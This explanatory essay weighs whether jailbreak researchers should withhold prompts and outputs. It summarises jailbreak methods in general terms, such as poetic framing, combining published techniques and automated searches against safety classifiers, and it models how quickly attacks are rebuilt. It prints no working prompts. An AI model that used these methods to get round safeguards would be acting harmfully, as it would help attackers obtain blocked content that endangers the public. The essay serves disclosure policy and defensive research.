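# Withholding jailbreak prompts and outputs: when it protects and when the attack is too easy to replicate

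## What do researchers hold back when they report a jailbreak, and why?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Researchers who find one often publish the discovery but withhold the prompts they used and the harmful answers the model gave. They want to warn developers and the public without giving the attack to every reader. Critics reply that withholding this material offers little protection when a reader can rebuild the attack in an afternoon.

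Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write replies to what users type (prompts). Developers train these models to refuse certain requests because a model that can help a chemistry student can also help a poisoner. Many developers also add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts or outputs and block harmful ones. Deciding what to refuse or block is hard because many skills are dual use, meaning that they have both honest and criminal uses. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave the example of finding weaknesses in software, which defenders do to fix them and attackers do to break in.

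The gravest worry is that a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. In its report on the stricter protections it calls ASL-3, Anthropic reasoned that someone using a model to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would probably have to jailbreak the model to get them. A jailbreak that worked for only one question would not get such a person far, but a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, might. Anthropic considered highly effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning kind.

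### The parts of a jailbreak

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains a jailbreak in its simplest form as extra text wrapped around a forbidden request. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and showed the effect with a single dangerous question. The model refused the question on its own but answered it in detail when a jailbreak prompt was added.

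The reusable part of a jailbreak prompt is the template, into which the user can insert any request. The full prompt is the template plus a specific request, and the output is the jailbroken model's answer.

Some jailbreaks have no fixed text to copy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a seed prompt, which is the plain harmful request, from an attack prompt, which is the same request after a jailbreak has transformed it. When the jailbreak rewrites the request itself, the reusable part is the procedure for rewriting it, so a researcher who wants to keep the attack private has to withhold that procedure too. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with known jailbreaks and reported that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but they withheld the prompts, templates, transformation procedures, code and detailed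 settings.

A template can draw out whatever information the model can provide on every subject the safeguards cover, but only until the developer blocks it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its files, the developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation. An output answers only one question, but it remains dangerous after a fix. Someone who has instructions for making a poison can still use them after the model that wrote them has been trained to refuse.

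### How much a report can disclose

Researchers can choose from at least seven levels of detail between saying nothing and publishing everything. These levels are not strictly ordered, since a researcher can publish the code and withhold the prompts, or the reverse.

| What the report discloses | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Reason to think a search will pay off | A warning, with nothing specific to repair |
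| Which models it affects | A choice of target | Users can switch models or add protections; the developer knows to look |
| The general class of method | A direction for the search | A class of attack to test for and train against |
| The components | Parts to combine and vary | Features for a classifier to catch |
| The template | A tool that takes any request and demands little skill | An exact case to reproduce, block and test again after the fix |
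| Working code | New attacks in quantity, including replacements for blocked ones | Tests in quantity, for every new version of the model |
| The outputs | The harmful content itself, with no need of the model | Evidence that the answers were really harmful |

Even disclosures in the top two rows can have large effects. According to CNAS, US officials received reports in June 2026 that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that it had only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The Commerce Department nonetheless barred foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access for a time. Maple and colleagues are also cautious at this level. They publish an overall grade for each model but pool the models when they report results by type of harm. They do this mainly because they cannot yet calculate proper margins of error for finer figures, but they expect to keep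 pooling the weapons results even if they can. A table showing which model is weakest on weapons would help attackers as much as buyers.

Code raises a harder problem, because a program that generates attacks remains useful after any one attack stops working. *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?*, from a small research project called Failure-First, describes the project's program for creating new attack prompts from old ones. The project published what the program tends to find and where it gets stuck, but kept the program and its starting prompts private.

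Two recent proposals for grading jailbreaks treat these levels as a matter of degree. CNAS would have officials ask how many people can obtain or reproduce an attack, and it ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique. Anthropic's draft scale gives separate scores to two things that withholding tends to combine: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and how much work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The first score can drop to zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique private and it is hard to find elsewhere. If the technique is so easy to find that it is effectively public, Anthropic gives it the full score regardless of what the reporter withheld.

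### Three kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms fit these choices best. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form the information takes, and three of his six forms apply here.

A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The exact wording of a jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, and so are harmful outputs that contain working instructions. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the details. The idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to make others try it. The class of a jailbreak method is an idea in this sense. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal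 Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea in its title, although the researchers withheld their poems.

Bostrom's attention hazard is the least obvious of the three. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find out which of them is worth pursuing. Pointing to a potent one shortens that search even if every fact about it was already in print. For jailbreaks, the pointing is done by headlines, success rates and the names of the models that failed. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the effort to conceal something may infer that it is valuable. (He also has a "template hazard", but by that he means harm spread by example, as with a bad role model. It has nothing to do with jailbreak templates.)

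Withholding prompts and outputs therefore deals with the data hazard, but anyone who reads the paper can still learn the idea, and the publicity may even grow.

### ADVERSA and its two reasons

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) shows how these considerations can conflict within a single page. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, retrained an open-weight model to write attack prompts and used it against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It tried five harmful tasks once on each model, in conversations of up to ten rounds, and a panel of three AI judges scored the replies. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. With one attempt per task and model, the rates are weak evidence of which model is safer. The paper's disclosure statement is more relevant here.

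Owiredu-Ashley named the general framings that had succeeded but withheld the exact wording, because precise templates "could provide operational uplift to adversarial users" without a matching benefit to research. Researchers can request the full material for replication. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three developers before publishing, explaining that the framings were widely known and that the study had identified no new technical vulnerability.

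Each reason is sensible alone, but they conflict. If the attack is so familiar that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have nothing to learn from it, attackers should have little to learn from it either, and the secrecy protects nobody. If the exact wording would give attackers something new, it would also be new to the developers, who could use it to defend their models.

The two can be reconciled if the class of method is old but the wording is new. A tested wording saves an attacker some trial and error, while a developer who already knows the class gains little from another example. That position is coherent, but it means secrecy offers little protection, because an attacker only has to repeat the trial and error, and three of the four successes in this experiment took a single round. Nor does it quite excuse withholding the prompts from developers, who could have used them to check whether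 a later fix had worked. Bostrom's attention hazard also weakens the argument that the methods are already widely known, since the paper reports which familiar framing worked on which named model.

The rest of the release makes it even harder to see how the paper decides what to withhold. Owiredu-Ashley lists the retrained attacker model among the released materials, along with the evaluation code and conversation logs. Anyone with powerful enough hardware can use that model to generate the kind of prompts the paper withholds. The paper also withholds the descriptions of two of the five tasks, although no model complied with either.

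Other researchers have divided this material differently. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) released a database of attack features and finished templates but locked the logs of prompts and responses in a password-protected archive, which is nearly the reverse of what Owiredu-Ashley did. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) has a public set of materials with sanitized prompts and scoring rules, and a restricted set with full transcripts for peer reviewers and the affected companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, sent the full text of its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to the leading developers before publishing a redacted version, and offers the full text on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers.

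The sharpest contrast with ADVERSA comes from work on prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent will read. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) withheld its dataset and the details of each attack only until every affected company had been notified and given time for repairs. This is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected developers first and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. It assumes that the developers can use what they learn, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they usually can.

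### The case for withholding and the case against

Publishing an attack can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that which side benefits more depends on factors such as whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the research community would discover the same thing independently. They accepted that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but warned against assuming the same of AI research.

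People who withhold details argue that publishing a working template helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker can use it at once, on any request, without understanding why it works, while a defender can learn most of what matters from the class of method and get the rest in private. Failure-First applies this reasoning to its own findings, treating the general patterns as valuable for defence and the specific prompts, some of which succeed more than 60% of the time against named models, as useful for attack. Publication is also irreversible. Maple and colleagues treated every release that way and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. By that standard, the small inconvenience of making honest readers write in for the details is justified if it stops even a few people from misusing a model to make weapons. Maple and colleagues also withhold because, once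 a test prompt is public, developers can train a model to refuse it without fixing the underlying weakness.

One argument against withholding is that attackers already know the techniques. Failure-First, which presents both sides, notes that some of the techniques in its catalogue have been public since 2022 and that a motivated adversary could find even the new ones. If so, someone intent on misuse can rebuild a withheld prompt, while outside researchers, small companies that build products on the model and sceptical readers must take the result on trust. Developers also feel less pressure to fix a flaw that nobody can demonstrate. *Moral Combat* (2026) acknowledges the risk of misuse but publishes the mechanics of its attack, on the ground that transparency moves developers to build better safeguards. Shen and colleagues gave a similar reason for sharing the prompts they had collected.

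Withholding may also take the place of more useful action. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking, half of which released their code or prompts. The reviewers found no other concrete countermeasure in the 27 that withheld them. Even counting generic advice to defenders as a countermeasure, only 7 of those 27 offered one, compared with 11 of the 27 that released their code or prompts.

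## How much of a withheld jailbreak can others rebuild?

People who call a jailbreak easy may mean that anyone who had it could use it, that a reader could rebuild it from the published description, or that others would find it without a description. The case for withholding it depends on which of these is true.

A jailbreak template takes almost no skill to use, whereas an attack that runs over many rounds of conversation may need someone who can read each reply and adjust. The easier an attack is to use, the stronger the reason to withhold it. How easily others can reconstruct it depends on how close the published description is to a working prompt. If the two are close, hiding the prompt achieves little unless the finders also hide the description. Even complete secrecy works only until other people discover the attack themselves, so if they will do so within a month, it delays them by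 at most a month.

A jailbreak that takes seconds to use may still be hard to rebuild, so its ease of use doesn't show that withholding it is pointless. But if a paper tells readers where to look, they may be able to rebuild the attack much faster than the researchers found it, so months of research don't show that withholding it works. Similarly, a safe's combination is easy to use and very hard to guess, but it is much easier to work out with a hint that the owner chose a birthday.

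How much others can rebuild also depends on who is trying. Most published measurements come from professional testers or from AI agents that can write and run code, and an ordinary user may need much longer or give up.

### Adversarial poetry

In November 2025 Bisconti and colleagues, mainly from the research group Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome, tested 25 models from nine companies with harmful requests written as verse. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons, hacking, manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. They sent each poem to each model once, with no follow-up, and the models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. The team withheld the poems and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. They told *Wired* magazine that making such prompts is easier than one might think.

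A second experiment seems to put a number on that remark. The team took 1,200 harmful requests from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had a language model turn each one into verse in a single step. The converted requests succeeded about 43% of the time. That is about 70% of the original attack's 62% success rate, but this ratio may not show how much of the attack's strength an outsider with a chatbot could recover.

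The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the two figures come from different sets of requests. Eight of the 20 poems concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the benchmark spreads its requests evenly over 12 categories, which include defamation, intellectual property and specialised advice. Models refuse requests about some of these subjects more often than others, so the gap between 62% and 43% reflects the subjects as well as the quality of the verse. The team also gave the converter five of the withheld poems as examples of style, which no outsider would have.

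Those examples probably made the automatic verses better than an outsider's first attempts would be. But the converter had only one attempt at each request, while a person who is refused can rewrite the poem and try again. The two averages do not show which effect is larger. They are also harder to interpret because an answer counted as unsafe if the model willingly engaged with the harmful request, even if it supplied no usable instructions.

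A fair test would give new writers only the published paper, assign them the same 20 requests and the same models, and record how many attempts they needed. Bisconti and colleagues did not set out to test this, and their follow-up paper addresses a slightly different question. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that 40 prompts written as stories also worked across all the model families tested, again with single prompts and no adjustment for each model.

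*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) then tested the poems' elements separately to see which mattered, and found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. This mostly helps someone trying to rebuild the attack. If the poems had depended on one unusual device, keeping it secret would have stopped readers who did not know it from reproducing the attack. But the 20 withheld poems seem to belong to a large family of texts that work.

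The idea also spread quickly, and by December 2025 *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) had extended it to Portuguese. Together these papers are strong evidence that withholding the poems did not contain the idea. They are weaker evidence about how long a newcomer would need to write what the withheld texts would have supplied, a poem that works on a particular model for a particular dangerous request.

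### Attacks rebuilt from research papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured reconstruction on a larger scale. Its system reads a paper about a jailbreak and produces a working program without human help. One AI agent extracts the method and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends it back for correction. The system then runs the finished attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported.

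It rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. One rebuilt attack scored 16 points below its original and another scored 20 points above. The typical gap, regardless of direction, was 5.7 points, which is still small.

These results fit the critics' claim that an attack can be rebuilt in an afternoon, but they apply less directly to withheld prompts. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the agents could consult the original researchers' code. Where a paper printed its templates, the planning agent copied them word for word. The system therefore often started with the text that a cautious researcher would have withheld. *Jailbreak Foundry* mainly tests whether withholding code protects an attack when the paper explains everything else.

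The eight attacks without usable public code are the best test of how much others can rebuild. Their original papers reported an average success rate of 90.0%, and the rebuilt versions averaged 85.6%. Six rebuilt versions were weaker than the originals, the worst by 11.8 points, and two were slightly stronger. The typical gap was 5.2 points, about the same as for the whole set. Rebuilt versions of the attacks with code were about two points stronger than the originals on average. Missing code therefore made some difference, but all eight rebuilt attacks still worked at least 75% of the time.

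Those eight may have been unusually easy to describe, since researchers with a simple method have less need to publish code. For a more direct comparison, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once with the original code and once from the paper alone. The versions built with code averaged 86.3%, and those built without it averaged 66.5%. The loss varied with the complexity of the attack. Two of the simpler attacks lost about five points without their code, while the one that lost most fell by 48.6 points. The average loss may not be typical, because the researchers picked some of the five for having rebuilt versions that beat the published results by the widest margins. The pattern still makes sense, because an elaborate attack depends on many small settings that a paper leaves out, while a simple one consists mostly of its text. To withhold a simple attack, a researcher would need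 to hide that text.

Published success rates can help others rebuild a withheld attack. When a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the original, the system tried again to find and repair the fault. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. The system needed the published figure to do this, because otherwise it could not have distinguished a faulty copy from a weak attack. If a paper withholds its prompts but reports a success rate for every model, anyone rebuilding them can likewise see when their version still needs work.

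A faithful copy may also have little value if the models have changed. Most of the original tests used the older models GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5% and six attacks failed completely, but one still succeeded 94% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a sharper change on a fixed set of prompts that attacking AI systems had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, both without the extra classifiers that protect the public service. The gap exaggerates the general improvement, because the prompts were designed to beat the older models. But it does show how quickly an exact prompt can stop working, whether an attacker copied it from a paper or rebuilt it.

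Neither experiment covers the case where the prompts themselves are missing. He and Li (2026) came closer to that case in *For Research Purpose Only*, where a coding agent built a working attack from their written principles in all five runs, at about $3 per run.

### New combinations of known techniques

Some jailbreaks are easy to find even without a description to work from. In September 2025, Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article on disclosure with Gleave, found a universal jailbreak while doing unrelated safety research. It took two to three hours to get the attack working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models tested, without being adjusted for each. Barton-Cooper withheld the prompt and published only a general description and the test results. Barton-Cooper later searched the literature and found that every component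 of the attack was already public.

The figure of two to three hours covers only the last step, because Barton-Cooper had already built a research tool for another purpose that contained much of what the attack needed. Someone starting from nothing would have taken longer, but other safety researchers build similar tools, and an attacker could too.

A jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny independently developed an attack similar to Barton-Cooper's slightly older one, and published the prompt, which worked on GPT-5.2. Barton-Cooper's exact prompt stayed private, but withholding it could delay public knowledge of the general approach only until Pliny's post appeared. Security researchers have estimated how often people independently rediscover software flaws, but this one case does not establish a rate for jailbreaks.

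FAR.AI reached a similar result deliberately. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, auditors combined known techniques and found universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models. They concluded that jailbreaks often become more effective in combination, so developers who test their models against one known technique at a time will miss important weaknesses. However, the auditors are specialists, and a beginner who knew the same techniques might not do as well.

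Listing an attack's components can reveal much of it, even when a report quotes none of its text. When every component is public, the secret is which ones the attack uses and how it combines them. Suppose the literature contains 30 techniques and an attack uses four. There are 27,405 ways to choose four techniques from 30, but a report that names the four leaves only their order and wording to work out.

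An attacker does not need that particular set of four, though. If one combination in a hundred works, an attacker choosing at random would find one in about a hundred tries on average, even without the report. If only one in a million works, the report would help an attacker much more. The share of attacks that succeed therefore matters more than the number of possible attacks, and it depends on how well the developer has defended the model.

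Barton-Cooper's later experiments also show that a list of an attack's components leaves out information needed to rebuild it. Barton-Cooper removed the attack's six parts one at a time to see which mattered. One part made no difference on any model tested, which surprised even the attack's author. Removing another cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who knew all six parts would still have to learn how to express each one and which to rely on for a given model. They could learn this by trial and error if the model's developer allowed enough attempts.

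The same prompt's success rate depended heavily on the target model's defences. It worked almost every time on several open-weight models but 0% of the time on three recent Anthropic models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). Many other prompts would probably have worked just as well on those open-weight models.

### Strongly defended systems

The best evidence that some jailbreaks are hard to find comes from attempts to break Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that Anthropic places around its models. People spent more than 3,700 hours trying and found only one fully successful attack, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute has a team that attacks leading companies' safeguards and reports the weaknesses to them.

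UK AISI then broke the classifiers with an automated method that produced a universal attack. Running the method against Anthropic's system took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. A similar run against a classifier protecting GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost about $210. Working out how to conduct the search was harder and took months of research. UK AISI withheld the code, the attack texts and some details of the method.

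This case also provides a rare measurement of how long a human expert takes to reconstruct an attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Someone working only from the public description would presumably need longer, although coding agents may shorten the work as they improve. An attacker could use the finished text immediately but would need weeks of skilled work to recreate it, so the text is worth withholding.

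The number of queries is a further obstacle. The institute attacked OpenAI's classifier from accounts that the company had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that triggered the classifier so often would probably lose access long before the search finished. A criminal could spread the queries over many accounts, but that costs more and gives the company more chances to notice.

By contrast, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the same institute's testers later developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 says the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI reproduced and addressed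 the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These jailbreaks allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they did not appear to make it less capable. In a few hours, skilled people seem to have achieved more than OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on powerful chips. The best universal jailbreak from that search completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and none after OpenAI had strengthened its defences.

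The institute's testers had several advantages over real attackers. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations for misuse, had the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. With that information, a tester can see which part of a prompt caused a refusal and change it, while an outsider often sees only that the request failed. The team had also spent years attacking the safeguards of the top AI companies. Six hours of their work could take a less experienced group without this access weeks, although OpenAI doesn't estimate the difference.

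How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the subject of the requests. The institute tested its automated attack on Anthropic's system with questions about biological misuse, while the jailbreaks found within hours concerned hacking. Developers have put more effort into guarding against some dangers than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The time taken to jailbreak a model therefore means little unless the testers also report which kind of harm they tested.

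The time needed to find a jailbreak also varies between models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The difference applied to certain kinds of malicious request, and the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Someone who withholds a prompt because the last model took weeks to break may be dealing with one that takes hours, or the reverse.

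By September 2026, at least one system had become harder to jailbreak. Four private testing firms attacked GPT-6 Astra with more information about its safeguards than ordinary users have. OpenAI says none of them found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to perform the task. OpenAI's own testers, who could also see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and the company then added defences against them.

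A working prompt for a system that resists four professional teams would be hard to replace, so withholding it could delay an attacker for a long time. When a tester can jailbreak a model in ten minutes, withholding one prompt delays a similarly skilled attacker by about ten minutes. It may delay an unskilled attacker for longer, but only if nobody else has published a working prompt.

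## How can the protection from withholding be estimated?

The protection from withholding depends on how long it delays attackers, how many people want to use the attack, and when the developer fixes the flaw. Even a short delay may matter a great deal if thousands of people want to use the attack, but a delay of any length protects nobody if no one does or if the flaw is already fixed. A simple calculation can combine guesses about these factors. The estimate is only as good as the guesses, but the calculation shows which ones affect it most.

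### Days of use prevented

Suppose researchers withhold a jailbreak, and interested attackers take m days on average to obtain the method another way, for example by reconstructing it from the paper, rediscovering it or getting it from someone else. The developer fixes the flaw after T days. Each attacker could have used a published method for all T days, but can use the withheld one only from when they obtain it until the fix. The difference, D, is the number of days of use that withholding prevents per attacker.

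To calculate D, assume that an attacker who still lacks the method is equally likely to get it on any given day. The chance of still lacking it after t days is then e^(−t/m), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Adding up that chance over all the days until the fix gives the average number of days prevented:

D = m(1 − e^(−T/m))

Four hypothetical cases show how this works. Where no fix arrives, the count stops after 365 days.

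| Average time to get the method another way (m) | Time until the fix (T) | Days of use prevented (D) | Days of use remaining (T − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 60 days | about 7 | about 53 |
| 540 days | 30 days | about 29 | about 1 |
| 7 days | No fix within 365 days | about 7 | about 358 |
| 540 days | No fix within 365 days | about 265 | about 100 |

In the first case, nearly every attacker has the method long before the fix, so withholding prevents only 7 of the 60 days of use. In the second case, the fix arrives before most attackers would have found the method, so withholding prevents almost all the use. D is never larger than m or T.

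Rough guesses are therefore often good enough. If the fix takes 30 days, it hardly matters whether attackers would need 540 days or 2,000, because withholding prevents 29 days of use in the first case and 30 in the second. If attackers need only a week, it hardly matters whether the fix takes two months or a year. Researchers need careful estimates only when the fix and the attackers' replication would take similar amounts of time.

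### From days to harm

The harm prevented is D multiplied by the number of attackers who would have used the publication and by the extra harm each would do per day with it, compared with their next best tool. The number of attackers excludes people who would never have read the publication and people who already had something as good.

That last number depends on the jailbreak's capability gain. If a freely available model answers the same requests equally well, the gain is zero, and so is the whole product, however long the secret lasts and however many people want the jailbreak. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 may have had close to zero gain. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find and exploit the same software flaws. Maple and colleagues apply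 a similar test when they withhold details that could "materially increase attack capability".

Attack success rates are easy to find in papers, but they are a poor substitute for harm per day. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that the rate combines several things, including how fully the model complied, how dangerous the answer was and how much the attack cost. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time may do more harm than one that works 90% of the time if the first gives a patient attacker something no other tool offers and the second produces only information found in any library. The paper recommends reporting these quantities separately, along with a curve showing how many of the attacker's goals succeed as attempts increase. The curve would be especially useful for estimating protection, since few attackers give up after one refusal.

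The capability gain can also disappear before any fix arrives. Suppose that in the fourth case an unprotected model becomes as capable as the jailbroken one after 90 days. The jailbreak then provides no extra capability, so the count should stop at day 90, and withholding prevents about 83 days of harmful use instead of 265.

### When publication brings a faster fix

These figures apply if the developer repairs the flaw equally fast whether or not the method is published, but critics of withholding expect publicity to speed up the repair. If the developer fixes the flaw T′ days after publication, attackers can use the method for T′ days, compared with an average of T − D days if the researchers withhold it. Publication therefore gives attackers less time only if T′ is less than T − D.

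In the first case, T − D is 53 days, so publication must lead to a fix in under 53 days instead of 60, which a little extra pressure on the developer could achieve. In the second case, the fix would have to arrive in less than a day, which is hardly realistic. In the fourth, it would have to arrive within about 100 days, which might be easy if the developer has been ignoring a flaw it could repair. But if the model is open-weight and already in circulation, publicity can't repair it, so publication can only add to the harm.

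The comparison also assumes that the same number of attackers use the method whether or not the prompt is published. A ready-made prompt may attract people who would never have looked for one. If it doubles the number of attackers in the first case, publication is better than withholding only if it leads to a fix within about 26 days.

### The assumptions

The formula assumes that an attacker who doesn't yet have the method has the same chance of obtaining it every day. But reconstruction often takes a certain amount of work, so early success is less likely. The company researcher who needed several weeks to reproduce UK AISI's automated attack had little chance of finishing on the first day. If every attacker in the fourth case needed exactly 540 days, withholding would prevent all 365 days of use in the first year, not the 265 the formula gives. The difference is smaller when T is short.

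A more serious problem is that one public rediscovery ends the secret for everyone. The time m must account for the chance that somebody else posts the method, so considering only how long one person would take can easily overestimate it. Suppose 20 people are searching independently, each would need 540 days on average, and each would post the result. The first will succeed after about 27 days on average. In the fourth case, the protection then falls from 265 days to 27.

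The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily with each day of use. This may be true for a fraudster who uses a model every day, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer can get it in an hour. Withholding prevents that harm only if the fix arrives before the attacker finds the method, which has a probability of e^(−T/m). In the earlier examples, this is about 0.02% in the first case, where a week's secrecy only delays the harm, and 95% in the second. A weapons project that needs dozens of answers over several weeks falls between the daily fraudster and the person who needs one answer.

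Finally, the formula assumes the fix works completely. If the developer blocks the exact prompt but close variants still work, T should be the time until those variants also stop working.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Legal scholars and security researchers were debating this balance long before chatbots. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asked when computer security experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right.

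Swire's model has two variables: how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, so openness is better. In the military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so secrecy is better. In the information-sharing case, it helps both a lot, and the choice is harder. When it helps neither much, the information is effectively in the public domain.

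A jailbreak can fall into any of these groups. An old prompt that already circulates online belongs in the public domain group, and a new attack on an open-weight model that nobody can repair resembles the military case. Publishing a universal jailbreak that the developer does not know about but could fix would help both attackers and defenders, so telling the developer privately is a good option.

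In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire used a pit covered with leaves to explain what makes secrecy work. An intruder may fall in the first time, but a survivor knows where the pit is and can tell others. The value of hiding it therefore depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they share what they learn. All three affect m. Swire also noted that openness changes the defence over time, because attacks teach the defenders and make them accountable for repairs. The formula represents this change as the difference between T and T′.

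Swire's example concerns a hidden defence, whereas withholding a jailbreak hides a weakness. The same reasoning applies, because attackers who can easily probe a system will find the weakness without being told. How easily they can probe it depends on where the software runs. In a 2004 exchange on the *Full Disclosure* mailing list, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this may not be possible when the program runs on someone else's system. The same limit applies to chatbots that run on their developers' computers, but not to models that people have downloaded.

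The security blogger Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its factors as high or low without giving them numbers. Swire replied on Shostack's blog and agreed that how much attackers learn from an attack is often hard to estimate. The formula above has the same weakness, which is more visible because someone has to supply numbers for m and the harm per day.

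Swire also responded to a second point from Shostack, that an attacker may need only good enough information because repeated attempts can supply the rest. Swire accepted that, if this is right, there is less reason to withhold. For jailbreaks, this means m should be the time until the attacker finds any equally useful method.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe divide Swire's two variables into more specific factors. The first factor on the attackers' side is counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers or read it in someone else's paper. The second is whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. They may not notice a report or may find it too difficult to follow, or using it may require expertise and equipment they lack.

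Together these factors point to a middle group of attackers, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the publication but not to make the discovery themselves. A working template extends this zone to less skilled attackers.

A single average for m can hide this group. Suppose 10 experts would each need a week to find a jailbreak and 200 less skilled people would each need 540 days, with a fix after 60 days. Withholding prevents about 70 days of use among the experts and about 11,400 among the others. Someone who tested only whether an expert could rebuild the jailbreak would conclude that withholding it protects almost nothing. The larger figure assumes that the experts keep the method to themselves. If one of them posts it after a week, that figure falls to about 1,400 days.

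In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages for fear of misuse. Two master's students replicated it to show that holding part of it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer such arguments by considering all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They add that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper when very few could have had the original idea.

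Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend that researchers who expect someone else to publish the same thing soon ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would not lower m to account for such publications. Otherwise, if each of the 20 searchers expects the others to post the jailbreak, each will think that withholding it gains only 27 days, even though they could prevent 265 days of use per attacker in the first year if all of them kept it private.

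This argument is persuasive for researchers who might agree on a common rule, but less so when the other likely publisher is someone like the jailbreaker Pliny, who has no reason to follow it. An estimate of what one decision to withhold will achieve has to count Pliny among those who might publish, although a proposal for a norm can leave out of that count the people who would obey it.

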